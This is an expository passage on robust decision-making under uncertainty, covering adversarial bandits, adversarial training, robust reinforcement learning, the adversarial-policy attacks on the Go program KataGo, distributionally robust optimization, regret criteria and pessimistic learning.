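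The bound is weaker than it may seem. If the thief uses both doors equally often, an agent who always chose the same door would have let him in on 50 nights out of 100, so the bound allows nearly 67 break-ins. It also assumes that the adversary fixed all the losses beforehand. According to *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), such a bound need not hold against an adversary who reacts to the agent's past choices, though a variant called Exp3.P has a similar bound that holds with high probability even against such an adversary.

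Comparing the guard's results with those of always watching one door is also less meaningful when the thief reacts. If the guard had always watched the back door, the thief would have noticed and used the front. The model also cannot represent a burglary that bankrupts the firm, because it caps every loss at 1 and starts each round afresh.

### Training against an attack

Adversarial training prepares a model for an opponent by attacking it while it learns. Let θ be the model's adjustable weights, *x* an input, *y* the correct answer and δ the attacker's change to the input, which can be no larger than a radius *r*. The objective is

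$$\min_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le r}\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\right]$$

Training alternates between an inner attack and an outer update. In the attack, the program holds θ fixed and looks for the δ that raises the loss most. In the update, it keeps the altered input and changes θ to lower the loss on it.

In an invented example, a robot adds up 11 sensor readings, each multiplied by a weight, and drives on if the total is positive. In front of an obstacle, one reliable sensor reads −1 and ten faint ones read −0.2 each. With every weight at 1, the total is −3 and the robot stops. An attacker who can shift each reading by 0.3 raises the reliable sensor's reading to −0.7 and the faint ones to +0.1 each. The total becomes +0.3, and the robot drives into the obstacle.

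For the outer update, we can use the perceptron learning rule, which here subtracts the altered readings from the weights. This raises the reliable sensor's weight to 1.7 and lowers the weights of the other ten, whose readings the attacker can reverse, to 0.9 each. Under the same attack, the total is now 1.7 × (−0.7) + 10 × 0.9 × 0.1 = −0.29, so the robot stops.

In this example the worst attack is obvious, but in a neural network the program has to search for it, usually in small steps, and may miss it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the security of machine learning, describes the resulting contest between attackers and defenders. Adversarial training stopped attacks that take a single step, so attackers developed ones that take several. More generally, the paper argues that published defenses respond to specific attacks and usually don't resist others.

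Adversarial training can make attacks succeed less often without removing every weakness. *Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. A trained attacker fooled the network in 91.2 percent of attempts. Adversarial training cut this to 16.2 percent and lowered accuracy on unaltered data only from about 96 to 94.5 percent. But a new attacker trained against the improved network found a weak spot that the first had not exploited.

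### Opponents that push

Control engineers had a theory of worst-case disturbances long before deep learning. In H-infinity control, the designer limits the worst ratio of output energy to disturbance energy:

$$\|T\|_\infty^2=\sup_{w\ne0}\frac{\sum_t\|y_t\|^2}{\sum_t\|w_t\|^2}$$

Suppose a robot corrects 10 percent of its sideways error at every step, while gusts push it 1 centimetre to one side or the other. If the directions are random, its squared error averages about 5.3. If every gust comes from the same side, the robot ends up 10 centimetres off course, with a squared error of 100. For a robot that corrects half its error at each step, these figures are only 1.3 and 4. Testing with random gusts would greatly understate the error an opponent could cause in the first robot.

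Morimoto and Doya brought this idea to reinforcement learning in 2005, using one learner to control the system and another to disturb it. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues extended it to neural networks in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They reasoned that many modelling errors act like extra forces. For example, if the floor has more friction than the simulator assumes, an extra force opposes the robot's motion. Their adversary pushes on a simulated robot at chosen points, such as a hopper's foot, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. Training alternates between improving the robot with the adversary fixed and improving the adversary with the robot fixed.

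Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies for each task. With no adversary pushing, the best adversarially trained two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, though the best hopper and swimmer scored slightly lower than the ordinarily trained ones. The adversarially trained robots also coped better with changes in mass and friction that they had not met in training. The force available to the adversary corresponds to the radius. If it is too large, the robot can't do the task and learning becomes unstable.

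Alternating training can also cycle without settling. If the guard and the thief each respond only to the other's latest choice, they keep switching doors and never learn to choose by coin flip. One remedy is to train against several adversaries at once. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (2023) reports that training against one adversary made policies fairly robust to random noise in their actions, but policies trained against a group did better against a new adversary trained to defeat the finished policy.

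An adversary can also leave the world alone and change what the agent observes. If ν(*s*) is the false state that he shows the agent when the true state is *s*, the agent's problem is

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\nu:\,d(\nu(s),s)\le r}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^tR\big(s_t,\pi(\nu(s_t))\big)\right]$$

Suppose an adversary can shift the robot's measured distance to a wall by up to 5 centimetres. The adversary can produce a reading of 45 centimetres when the true distance is 40 or 50, so a policy that uses only the current reading has to act the same way in both places. Remembering earlier readings might help the robot tell them apart. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) distinguishes this problem from a robust MDP, where the uncertainty is in the transitions.

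In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) address the instability caused by adversaries that push too hard. They set the adversary's reward to the ratio of the controller's total cost to the total squared force, an idea from H-infinity control. If doubling the squared force raises the cost by only 50 percent, the ratio falls, so the adversary gains nothing by pushing harder. The ratio has no formal H-infinity guarantee, because it measures the damage done by one trained adversary rather than by the worst possible one.

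They tested the method on a simulated cart that balances two linked poles, with 20 training runs per method. The adversary could push with a force of up to 5 in training, and the tests applied a constant sideways force. Lower costs are better:

| Force in the test | Lee and Lee | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.08 | 0.91 (random pushes in training) |
| 2 | 0.62 | 2.54 (random pushes in training) |
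| 4 | 2.63 | 5.13 (Pinto and colleagues) |
| 6 | 7.29 | 8.01 (Pinto and colleagues) |

Training against a learned opponent clearly prepared the controller better than random pushes did here. But at a force of 6, the poles still fell in 78 percent of episodes, and the cost was only marginally lower. On an easier task with a single pole and no force, the method had a cost of 1.91, compared with 0.61 for ordinary training. The differences from the best alternative on that task were within the variation between runs, however. The tests also don't show how the controller would do against an opponent trained to beat it.

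### Average and worst-case strength in Go

The board game Go provides a much harder test of this kind. KataGo, a free Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself and plays far better than any human. Its opponents can only place stones or pass, and the rules are fully known.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversaries could query its neural network on any position but couldn't read its weights. The first one got KataGo to pass too early and won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. The researchers then added a rule that prevented this and trained another adversary. This one got KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captured the ring because KataGo didn't detect the threat in time.

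This "cyclic" attack won over 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72 percent even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training the adversary took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help during play.

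KataGo's developer began to include such positions in its training in December 2022, and the original attack soon stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against the improved networks. They also tried two defenses of their own. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the blind spot. None of the defenses withstood new adversaries:

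| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
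| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, an account by the research institute FAR.AI, reports that the cyclic attack's win rate against the December 2023 network fell to 27 percent when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The separately trained attacker in the table won only 4 percent of games when the defended program searched 4,096 positions. KataGo's developer pointed out in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that several of the new attacks still target ring-shaped groups. So most of the defeats come from one weakness that training has not removed, even though amateurs easily learn to avoid it.

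Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing. In their nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so they suggest that producing varied attacks faster might eventually lead to a robust program. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, and KataGo's release notes of May 2026 describe training as still under way, so these win rates may not apply to current networks. Tseng and colleagues also list language models among other systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs, and *Position* finds that machine-learning defenses seldom resist attacks they weren't built for.

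KataGo could represent every position in these games, and its training could in principle have reached all of them. But it trained against copies of itself, which presumably seldom built such rings or knew how to exploit them. Including a dangerous opponent in the set of possible opponents therefore does not protect an agent if the search for the worst case never finds that opponent.

### What a simulated opponent can miss

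Outside Go, the list of an adversary's possible moves is incomplete. An adversary that can only push a simulated robot can't make a glass wall invisible to the robot's sensors, and one that can only alter sensor readings can't remove the robot's wheels. Kim and Sreenath add that adversary-based training tries only some of the conditions a simulator can produce, so it may miss the worst case. In their simulation of a drone carrying an unusually heavy load on a long cable, the drone crashed in 25 percent of flights with the method of Pinto and colleagues and in none with Kim and Sreenath's. The comparison is rough, because they report 20 flights per method but also give crash rates of 12 and 16 percent, which 20 flights can't produce.

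A limited opponent can still find failures that random testing misses. Suppose a robot tips over only after one particular sequence of 20 left or right pushes. Random pushes match that sequence about once in a million attempts, so 10,000 random tests have roughly a 1 percent chance of revealing the fault. An adversary that gets some reward whenever the robot wobbles can build up the sequence push by push. In *Improved Robustness and Safety for Autonomous Vehicle Control with Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a driving policy had no collisions at first, but its performance dropped quickly as an adversary learned to disturb its steering and acceleration.

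Training against one kind of disturbance can also help with others that have similar effects, as training against pushes did with friction, but it is hard to predict when it will. Lee and Lee's controller, trained only against pushes, had the lowest average cost for eight of the nine combinations of pole weights they tried. For the ninth, with a light lower pole and a heavy upper one, its cost was 6.17, compared with 1.65 for a method whose adversary interferes with the controller's own actions.

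## How much performance does protection cost, and how is its level chosen?

A robot that takes the street because the canal gate might be shut gives up two minutes a trip if its best estimate is right. Operations researchers call such a loss the price of robustness. It is the performance under the nominal model that an agent gives up in exchange for protection. If π̂ is the best policy under the nominal model P̂, and πᵣ is the policy the agent picks when it guards against a radius of *r*, the price is

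$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\hat P}-V^{\pi_r}_{\hat P}$$

Protection can't improve average performance under P̂, because no policy beats π̂ there. But the robot's actual trip times depend on how often the gate is really shut. Suppose it is shut on half of all days, but ten checks found it shut only twice. The nominal model then predicts an average of 12 minutes for the canal and 14 for the street, so taking the street appears to add 2 minutes. The canal actually averages 15 minutes, so the cautious robot, which takes the street, saves a minute on average, and its slowest trip takes 17 minutes instead of 20.

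Whether caution pays on the true environment depends on what the truth is. Suppose two robots each check the gate ten times. One trusts its estimate and takes the canal if the gate was shut on fewer than four days. The other adds a radius of 0.15 and takes the canal only if the gate was shut on fewer than three. Averaged over many repetitions, their trips take:

| True chance that the gate is shut | No protection | Radius 0.15 |
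|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.17 minutes | 14.05 minutes |
| 0.2 | 12.24 minutes | 12.64 minutes |

Protection saves 0.12 minutes in the first city and adds 0.40 minutes in the second. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, conclude from earlier work that a robust decision may perform better on average on new data, but that this is not guaranteed and any gain is likely to be small. Subramanyam and colleagues' savings of up to 15 percent on power grids are larger, probably because their samples contained so few of the failures that mattered.

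### A budget for errors

The crudest robust plans are expensive because they let every number in the problem take its worst value at once. In *The Price of Robustness* (2004), Bertsimas and Sim put a limit Γ, which they call a budget, on how many can do so. Suppose a plan with quantities *x*ⱼ ≥ 0 has to satisfy Σ *a*ⱼ*x*ⱼ ≤ *b*, and each coefficient *a*ⱼ lies within *d*ⱼ of its estimate *â*ⱼ. The protected constraint is

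$$\sum_j\hat a_jx_j+\max_{|S|\le\Gamma}\sum_{j\in S}d_jx_j\le b$$

where *S* is the group of coefficients that go wrong. A budget of zero gives no protection, and a budget equal to the number of coefficients *n* gives Soyster's original worst case. If the errors are independent and symmetric, the chance that the plan breaks its limit is at most

$$e^{-\Gamma^2/(2n)}$$

even though more than Γ coefficients may go wrong.

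Suppose a delivery round has 100 legs, and each takes a minute, give or take half a minute. In the worst case the round takes 150 minutes. With a budget of 30, the planner allows 115 minutes, and the bound on the chance of running over is exp(−900/200), or about 1.1 percent. The real chance may be much lower. If each leg is equally likely to be half a minute fast or half a minute slow, fewer than one round in a thousand takes more than 115 minutes.

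The planner can save 35 minutes because independent errors tend to cancel. The budget must be about three times the square root of *n* to keep the bound at 1 percent. That is 30 errors out of 100 and 303 out of 10,000, but nearly all when there are only ten.

In Bertsimas and Sim's knapsack example, a planner picks the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit. Each item's weight may be off by 10 percent. The best unprotected load has a value of 5,592 and roughly an even chance of being too heavy. With a budget of about 37, the value falls by 1.5 percent to 5,506, and a tighter version of the bound shows that the chance of overload is no more than 0.57 percent. Full protection lowers the value by 5.5 percent to 5,283.

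These losses in performance are small partly because the errors are small. The bound also fails if the errors have a common cause. When snow slows all 100 legs together, the round takes 150 minutes, which is 35 minutes more than a budget of 30 errors allows.

### What a larger radius buys

For distributionally robust optimization, Gotoh and colleagues measure what the agent gets in return for the price. Their measure, worst-case sensitivity, is the rate at which a decision's worst-case average loss starts to rise as the radius grows from zero. For small *r*,

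$$\max_{P\in U_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]\approx\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell(x,Z)]+g(r)\,S(x)$$

where *S*(*x*) is the sensitivity of decision *x*, and *g*(*r*) is either *r* or √*r*, depending on the type of set. Minimizing the worst case is therefore almost the same as minimizing the average loss plus a penalty on sensitivity, and the radius sets the weight of the penalty.

The sensitivity depends on the type of set. For smooth divergences such as Kullback-Leibler, it is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss. The delivery records had an average loss of 1 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives a sensitivity of 3√2, or 4.24. At a radius of 0.1, the approximate worst average is 2.34 and the exact value is 2.57. For total variation, the sensitivity is the gap between the worst and best listed outcomes. It is 100 if the company has listed the crash and 10 if it hasn't, so a designer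 who forgets the crash will also think the decision is more robust than it is.

To choose a radius, a designer can plot the average loss and the sensitivity of the robust decision at many radii. The points trace a frontier, along which lowering one of the two raises the other. Gotoh and colleagues do this for a shop that buys an item for 2, sells it for 10 and loses another 4 for every customer it turns away. Demand is usually low but occasionally very high. With a chi-squared set, they get:

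| | Expected profit | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 13.2 | 211 |
| Radius 0.114 | 10.3 | 190 |
| Radius 1.7 | 3.3 | 186 |

The first step gives up 22 percent of the profit to cut sensitivity by about 10 percent (the paper reports 7.7 percent). The second gives up a further 7.0 of profit for a reduction of 4, so each point of sensitivity removed costs more than ten times as much as in the first. Few shops would accept that trade. Gotoh and colleagues don't name a correct point on the frontier, because the choice depends on how much the shop fears an error in its demand model.

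If every point on the frontier seems to give up too much expected profit, the designer can change the problem. For example, the supplier might agree to take back unsold items for 0.75 each in return for a fair fee paid in advance. At the largest order in the table, this agreement lowers sensitivity from 186 to 178 without changing expected profit, though a real supplier would probably charge more than the fair fee.

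The shop example also shows that a decision is "more robust" only relative to a particular set. Without protection, the shop orders 24 items. The chi-squared set at a radius of 1.7 raises the order to 44, because the largest losses come from turning many customers away. A set that caps the ratio of probabilities lowers it to 18. For small radii, that set's sensitivity depends only on how far the best outcomes lie below the average loss, and reducing this spread makes the large losses worse. The shop protected by this second set is more fragile than an unprotected one, as measured by the standard deviation of its losses.

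### When the worst loss and the worst regret disagree

Part of the price of robustness comes from what the agent tries to keep small. In the newsvendor problem, a seller orders newspapers before knowing the demand. Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, take a seller who buys at 0.10 and sells at 2. Demand follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, from which the seller has 1,000 observations. They compare three orders against a Wasserstein set with a radius of 10:

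| Rule | Order | Lowest expected profit in the set | Highest expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| Best worst-case profit (DRO) | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) raises the seller's lowest expected profit by only 0.21 and lowers the highest by 1.54. Its largest regret is also higher than with no protection. Regret here is how much less expected profit the seller makes than with the order that would have been best if the seller had known the demand distribution, but not each day's demand.

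A simpler case shows why the two protected orders lie on opposite sides of the unprotected one. Suppose demand will be either 90 or 110. The maximin order is 90, because profit is lowest when demand is 90 and any papers beyond that would go unsold. A seller who minimizes the largest regret orders more, because each unsold paper costs only 0.10 while each missed sale costs 1.90. This seller orders 109, which gives a regret of 1.90 whether demand is 90 or 110. If demand is 110, the maximin seller misses 20 sales and has a regret of 38.

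If each newspaper costs 1.90, an unsold paper is the more expensive mistake, so the order with the smallest regret falls to 91, close to the maximin order of 90. Fiechtner and Blanchet report that a larger radius can make the regret rule more cautious when stock is expensive, whereas the DRO order shrinks as the radius grows, whatever the prices.

In some problems, minimizing worst-case regret changes the nominal decision little or not at all. If the loss is smooth and only one decision is best under the nominal model, a small radius *r* moves the regret-based decision by an amount that shrinks faster than *r*, while DRO typically moves the decision in proportion to *r*. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that the nominal decision minimizes worst-case regret at every radius when the loss is quadratic and strictly convex, decisions and outcomes have no limits, and the Wasserstein distance is of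 order 2 or higher.

Kurtz and van Parys (2026), in *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, see a drawback of regret in the problem of where to put a depot when the cost is the average squared distance to customers. The regret of a site is its squared distance from the customers' true mean location, so minimizing worst-case regret picks the center of the means that the uncertainty set allows. If customers can be anywhere, that center is the nominal site, and the regret rule adds no protection. In their example with customers in a limited area, the regret-based site had a higher worst-case cost than the nominal site at every radius of the set.

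Fiechtner and Blanchet reply that the response to uncertainty should depend on how much there is to gain and to lose. Both positions are defensible because they suit different agents. A seller who goes bankrupt after one bad month needs the best worst-case profit, and it doesn't help that others would also have done badly. A large chain that can survive any month in the set loses more by ordering too cautiously. Regret is also harder to compute. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that finding the largest regret of a decision is NP-hard even for simple piecewise linear losses whose worst-case average is easy to find, although the problem with a single newspaper is still tractable.

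### Setting the radius

The traditional approach makes the uncertainty set large enough to contain the truth with a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. Gotoh and colleagues object that this probability is chosen without regard to the decision or its costs, so there is no reason to expect good results from it. Kurtz and van Parys add that neural networks and similar predictors are often accurate but have no useful error bounds, so it may be impossible to compute a 95 percent set.

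Kurtz and van Parys also tested how large a set should be when a buyer has to choose among 50 items with uncertain prices. For bell-curve prices, they drew ellipsoids of different sizes around the average price list, the largest of which contained 99 percent of the training data. The best compromises between average and worst cost came from ellipsoids at most about 12 percent as large as that one, measured in squared distance. These contained none of the observed price lists, so they conclude that the guarantee of classical robust optimization is useless in practice.

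That conclusion is too strong for this example. The robust buyer minimizes the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation. By the usual formulas for 50 normally distributed prices, the multiple is about 8.7 for the 99 percent ellipsoid and 3.0 for the ellipsoid that is 12 percent as large. The total bill exceeds its average by more than three standard deviations only about once in 700 purchases, so the smaller ellipsoid gives ample protection. A set that contains whole price lists protects every possible purchase at once, which is more than the buyer needs, because the buyer makes only one purchase and the errors in its prices partly cancel.

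**Validation data.** Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn advise tuning the ambiguity set's radius on held-back data. This bases the choice on measured performance, but usually only on the average, and the held-back data can be few or unrepresentative. In *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026) use held-back data to change the set's shape as well. They argue that a badly shaped set must be very large to include the true distribution, and that it then also includes many implausible ones.

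Suppose a model predicts that 95 percent of deliveries will arrive within 30 minutes, but only 85 percent of those in the held-back data do. The model underestimates the chance of a late delivery. Zhou and colleagues estimate such discrepancies at every probability level and adjust the model's outcomes to match. Here, the delivery time at the model's 85th percentile moves to 30 minutes. They apply the same adjustment to every distribution in the set, which shifts the set's center and changes the distances within it. In simulations and a study of power outages, they report lower regret than with ordinary Wasserstein sets, including sets around a retrained model. The correction can still reflect only errors that appear in the held-back data.

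**Penalties.** Hansen and Sargent's multiplier rule has no radius, but the designer still has to choose the penalty θ. They suggest asking how easily the available data could distinguish the nominal model from the worst-case model that θ produces. At the icy bridge, the nominal chance of ice was 0.5, and a θ of 5 led to a worst-case chance of 0.88. A statistician would mistake one model for the other about 8 percent of the time with ten mornings of records, and 31 percent of the time with one. A low θ is therefore easier to justify when records are few, because the designer can't use them to rule out the models it guards against.

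**Percentile criteria.** If the designer can put a distribution over models, the agent can ignore the worst few percent of them. Delage and Mannor studied this for MDPs in 2010. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest value *y* that it reaches in all but a share ε of the models:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\;y\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Pr_P\left(V^{\pi}_P\ge y\right)\ge1-\varepsilon$$

Suppose the chance of a wreck on the robot's shortcut is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.15. The safe route is worth 10, and the shortcut is worth more than that in 61 percent of the models. With ε at 0.1, the shortcut's guaranteed value is 8.85, so the robot takes the safe route. It takes the shortcut only when ε is above 0.39. The criterion is easy to explain to a manager, but it does not account for how bad the outcomes are in the models it ignores. With ε at 0.1, an agent treats a 5 percent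 chance of a slightly late delivery the same as a 5 percent chance of a destroyed robot.

### Starting from the result that is needed

Sometimes a required result is easier to defend than a radius. A restaurant may have promised delivery in 15 minutes on average without anyone knowing how wrong the gate estimate could be. Info-gap theory, which Ben-Haim developed, fixes the largest acceptable loss *c* and looks for the decision that tolerates the most model error before exceeding it:

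$$\max_x\,\max\left\{r:\max_{P\in U_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]\le c\right\}$$

With ten checks of the gate, the canal's worst average at radius *r* is 12 + 10*r* minutes. If the restaurant needs an average of 15 minutes, the canal meets that target for errors up to 0.3 and the street meets it for any error, so the robot takes the street. If the restaurant needs 13 minutes, the canal meets the target for errors up to 0.1 and the street misses it even if the estimate is right, so the robot takes the canal. An agent with a more demanding target therefore has to rely more on its model.

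The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objected that info-gap is Wald's maximin under another name. To see this, let the agent choose *x* and *r* together, and let nature choose any model in *U*ᵣ. The agent's payoff is *r* if the loss is at most *c*, and minus infinity otherwise. The maximin choice in this game is the info-gap choice. Ben-Haim answers that a maximin agent needs to know how bad things can get, while an info-gap agent needs to know only what result it requires, and that agents given these different numbers may act differently.

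Sniedovich is right that when the worst-case loss rises continuously with the radius, an info-gap decision is also an ordinary maximin decision at the largest radius it tolerates. As Ben-Haim argues, though, it matters in practice which number the designer has to supply. Sniedovich's more serious objection is that the sets grow outward from an estimate that may be poor. Tolerating an error of 0.3 around an estimate of 0.2 doesn't help if the gate is shut on 60 percent of days, and the calculation doesn't show how likely that is.

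Robust satisficing, which Long and colleagues proposed in 2023, lets the target slip as the model gets worse and makes the rate of slippage κ as low as possible:

$$\min_{x,\,\kappa\ge0}\;\kappa\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]\le c+\kappa\,d(P,\hat P)\;\text{ for all }P$$

If the target is 13 minutes and the robot must pick one route, only the canal meets the target when the gate estimate is right. Its κ is 8.75, so each additional 0.1 of error in the estimate raises the upper bound on its time by 0.875 minutes. Kurtz and van Parys prove that, under convexity and some technical conditions, some satisficing solution is always a robust solution at some radius. In their depot example, a target 4 percent above the lowest nominal cost gave the same site as the robust solution with a radius of 0.1.

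Their own method avoids committing to any single radius. They define the adversarial regret of a decision at radius *r* as the gap between its worst-case loss and the best worst-case loss that anyone could achieve at that radius:

$$A(x,r)=\max_{P\in U_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x,Z)]-\min_{x'}\max_{P\in U_r}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(x',Z)]$$

Globalized adversarial regret optimization picks the decision whose largest gap over all the radii is smallest. For the robot, the largest gap on the canal is 6 minutes, when the radius is 0.8 and the gate may always be shut. The largest gap on the street is 2 minutes, when the radius is zero. If the robot takes the canal at random on a quarter of its trips, the gap never exceeds 1.5 minutes. To minimize ordinary regret, it would take the canal on 40 percent of trips, because ordinary regret also counts the time lost if the gate turns out to be always open.

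A designer can also let the gap grow with the radius. In Kurtz and van Parys's purchasing tests with bell-curve prices, versions with a growing gap gave better combinations of average and worst cost than the alternatives. Satisficing did almost as well, but its results were sensitive to the target. The gap-based method doesn't guarantee a small gap, and a large gap means that no decision does well at every radius.

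### Agents that learn under pessimism

An agent that learns by trial and error can lose more from caution than the price of robustness suggests, because caution also changes how it learns. An early example is a worst-case version of Q-learning that Matthias Heger proposed in 1994. Q-learning keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the value of each action in each state. Heger's version only ever lowers it, to the worst result so far:

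$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow\min\left\{Q(s,a),\;R+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right\}$$

Suppose the shortcut, worth 2 per step, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a wreck. With γ = 0.9, its true value is 19.8. After a single wreck, Heger's agent permanently values it at 2 and takes the safe route, worth 10. In 2003, Chris Gaskett tested the rule on a simulated path beside a cliff, where moves sometimes went astray, and found that this extreme pessimism could do more harm than good. As a compromise, he proposed a weighted average of the values of the best and worst next actions, where the designer chooses the weights.

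Current methods use uncertainty sets, but a fixed large radius can still cause trouble. Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, start with a small Kullback-Leibler radius and enlarge it as the agent improves. To decide how fast, they use the price λ from the dual formula, which shows how much value the agent loses per unit of radius at one step. Over a whole task, a slightly larger radius lowers the robust value at the rate

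$$-\frac{dV}{dr}=\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\lambda]$$

After each round of training, the method pulls the radius towards the designer's target and pushes it back in proportion to this rate. An agent that would lose a lot from more uncertainty therefore gets more time at the current level. The radius settles where the pull and push balance, which is below the target as long as λ is positive. The designer controls the final level of caution by setting the strength of the pull.

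Satheesh and colleagues report an average gain of 24.1 percent in reward under altered conditions, compared with ordinary training and with fixed or simpler schedules. One set of tests used PPO, a standard learning algorithm, and changed each physical property of a simulated robot at random by up to 50 percent. Higher scores are better:

| Robot | Ordinary training | Fixed large radius | Self-paced radius |
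|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Walker2d | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Humanoid | 127 | 128 | 215 |
| Hopper | 416 | 267 | 474 |

On Walker2d and Hopper, the fixed large radius did worse than no protection even under these large changes. The agent had failed to learn a good policy for either ordinary or changed conditions, rather than trading ordinary performance for robustness. This is perhaps because every action looks nearly worthless to an agent that assumes terrible consequences from the start. Such an agent also has little reason to try anything new.

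The average makes the advantage of the self-paced radius look more certain than it is. Each score comes from only five training runs, and the confidence interval for Humanoid is about 100 to 330. On Walker2d, the gain over ordinary training is within the margin of error. The policies are also weak by current standards. With changes of at most 10 percent, the self-paced HalfCheetah policy scored 2,339, whereas Cui and colleagues' DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 on the same robot in a different test. A gradual schedule may help a weak learning algorithm more than a strong one.

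## How can a cautious agent still learn?

An agent that avoids everything unfamiliar because it might be dangerous never learns whether it is. Suppose the delivery robot has driven one route 100 times, with an average score of 0.70, and another route 4 times, with an average of 0.90 (the numbers are invented, and higher is better). The second average may be far off because it comes from only 4 trips. The likely error shrinks with the square root of the number of trips, so suppose the robot allows a margin of error of 1/√*n* after *n* trips, which is 0.1 for the first route and 0.5 for the second.

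An optimistic agent adds the allowance to each average and takes the barely tested route, which scores 1.40 against 0.80 for the well-tested one. A pessimistic agent subtracts the allowance and takes the well-tested route, which scores 0.60 against 0.40.

Optimism is a standard way to make an agent explore, because its mistakes correct themselves. If the second route is worth only 0.60, its average falls as the robot drives it. After about 32 more trips, its optimistic estimate drops to the first route's 0.80, and the robot has lost 32 × 0.1 = 3.2. If the second route is worth 0.90, a pessimistic robot stays on the first route and loses 0.20 on every trip, which adds up to 3.2 after 16 trips. The loss continues for as long as the robot runs, because trips on the first route provide no evidence about the second.

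Optimism does better in this comparison only because a bad trip does so little harm. If the second route ended in the canal, the robot would not have 32 trips in which to correct its estimate.

### Two levers

Suppose a robot has to pull one of two levers in every round. One lever gives a reward of 1. The other destroys the robot, so it gets no reward from then on. The robot can only find out which lever is which by pulling one. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a pair of environments like this, identical except that the levers are swapped, to show that no agent can guarantee low regret without help.

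The robot has no evidence before its first pull, so its expected regret depends only on the probability *q* that it starts with the left lever. Over *T* rounds, that regret is *qT* if the left lever is deadly and (1 − *q*)*T* if the right one is. At least one of these is *T*/2 or more. A robot that flips a coin has an expected regret of 500 over 1,000 rounds and 5,000 over 10,000, so its average regret per round stays at 1/2. If the bad lever merely paid nothing, the robot would recognize it after one pull and have a regret of at most 1. A robot that refuses to pull either lever earns nothing, so its regret is *T* in both environments.

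The destroyed robot is in a trap, a state whose harm cannot be undone. Most guarantees in reinforcement learning assume that there are no traps, or that someone resets the agent after each episode. Kosoy also describes a definition of regret that ignores traps. It compares what the agent does with the best it could still do from its current state, so a robot at the bottom of the canal accumulates no further regret, because all its actions there are equally useless.

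Algorithms with guarantees of this kind tend to enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random. If a robot pulls a random lever in 1 percent of rounds, it has less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 1,000 rounds, even if it pulls the safe lever the rest of the time. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a more general result from 2021. An agent that is certain to learn the best policy in any environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. A cautious agent therefore has to learn about traps from a source other than its own experiments.

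### Learning from records alone

A cautious agent can learn from a record of what others did. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent must choose a policy from a fixed set of data, without trying anything. Pessimism loses its main drawback here, which is that it discourages an agent from gathering new data, because the agent can't gather any.

The usual method is to compute a value V̂(π) for every policy that is, with high probability, no higher than the true value *V*(π), and then to pick the policy π̂ with the highest V̂. Such a value is called a lower confidence bound. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using $\ell_p$ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short proof of why this works. Let π* be the best policy. The shortfall of the chosen policy is

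$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)=\big[V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\pi^*)\big]+\big[\hat V(\pi^*)-\hat V(\hat\pi)\big]+\big[\hat V(\hat\pi)-V(\hat\pi)\big]$$

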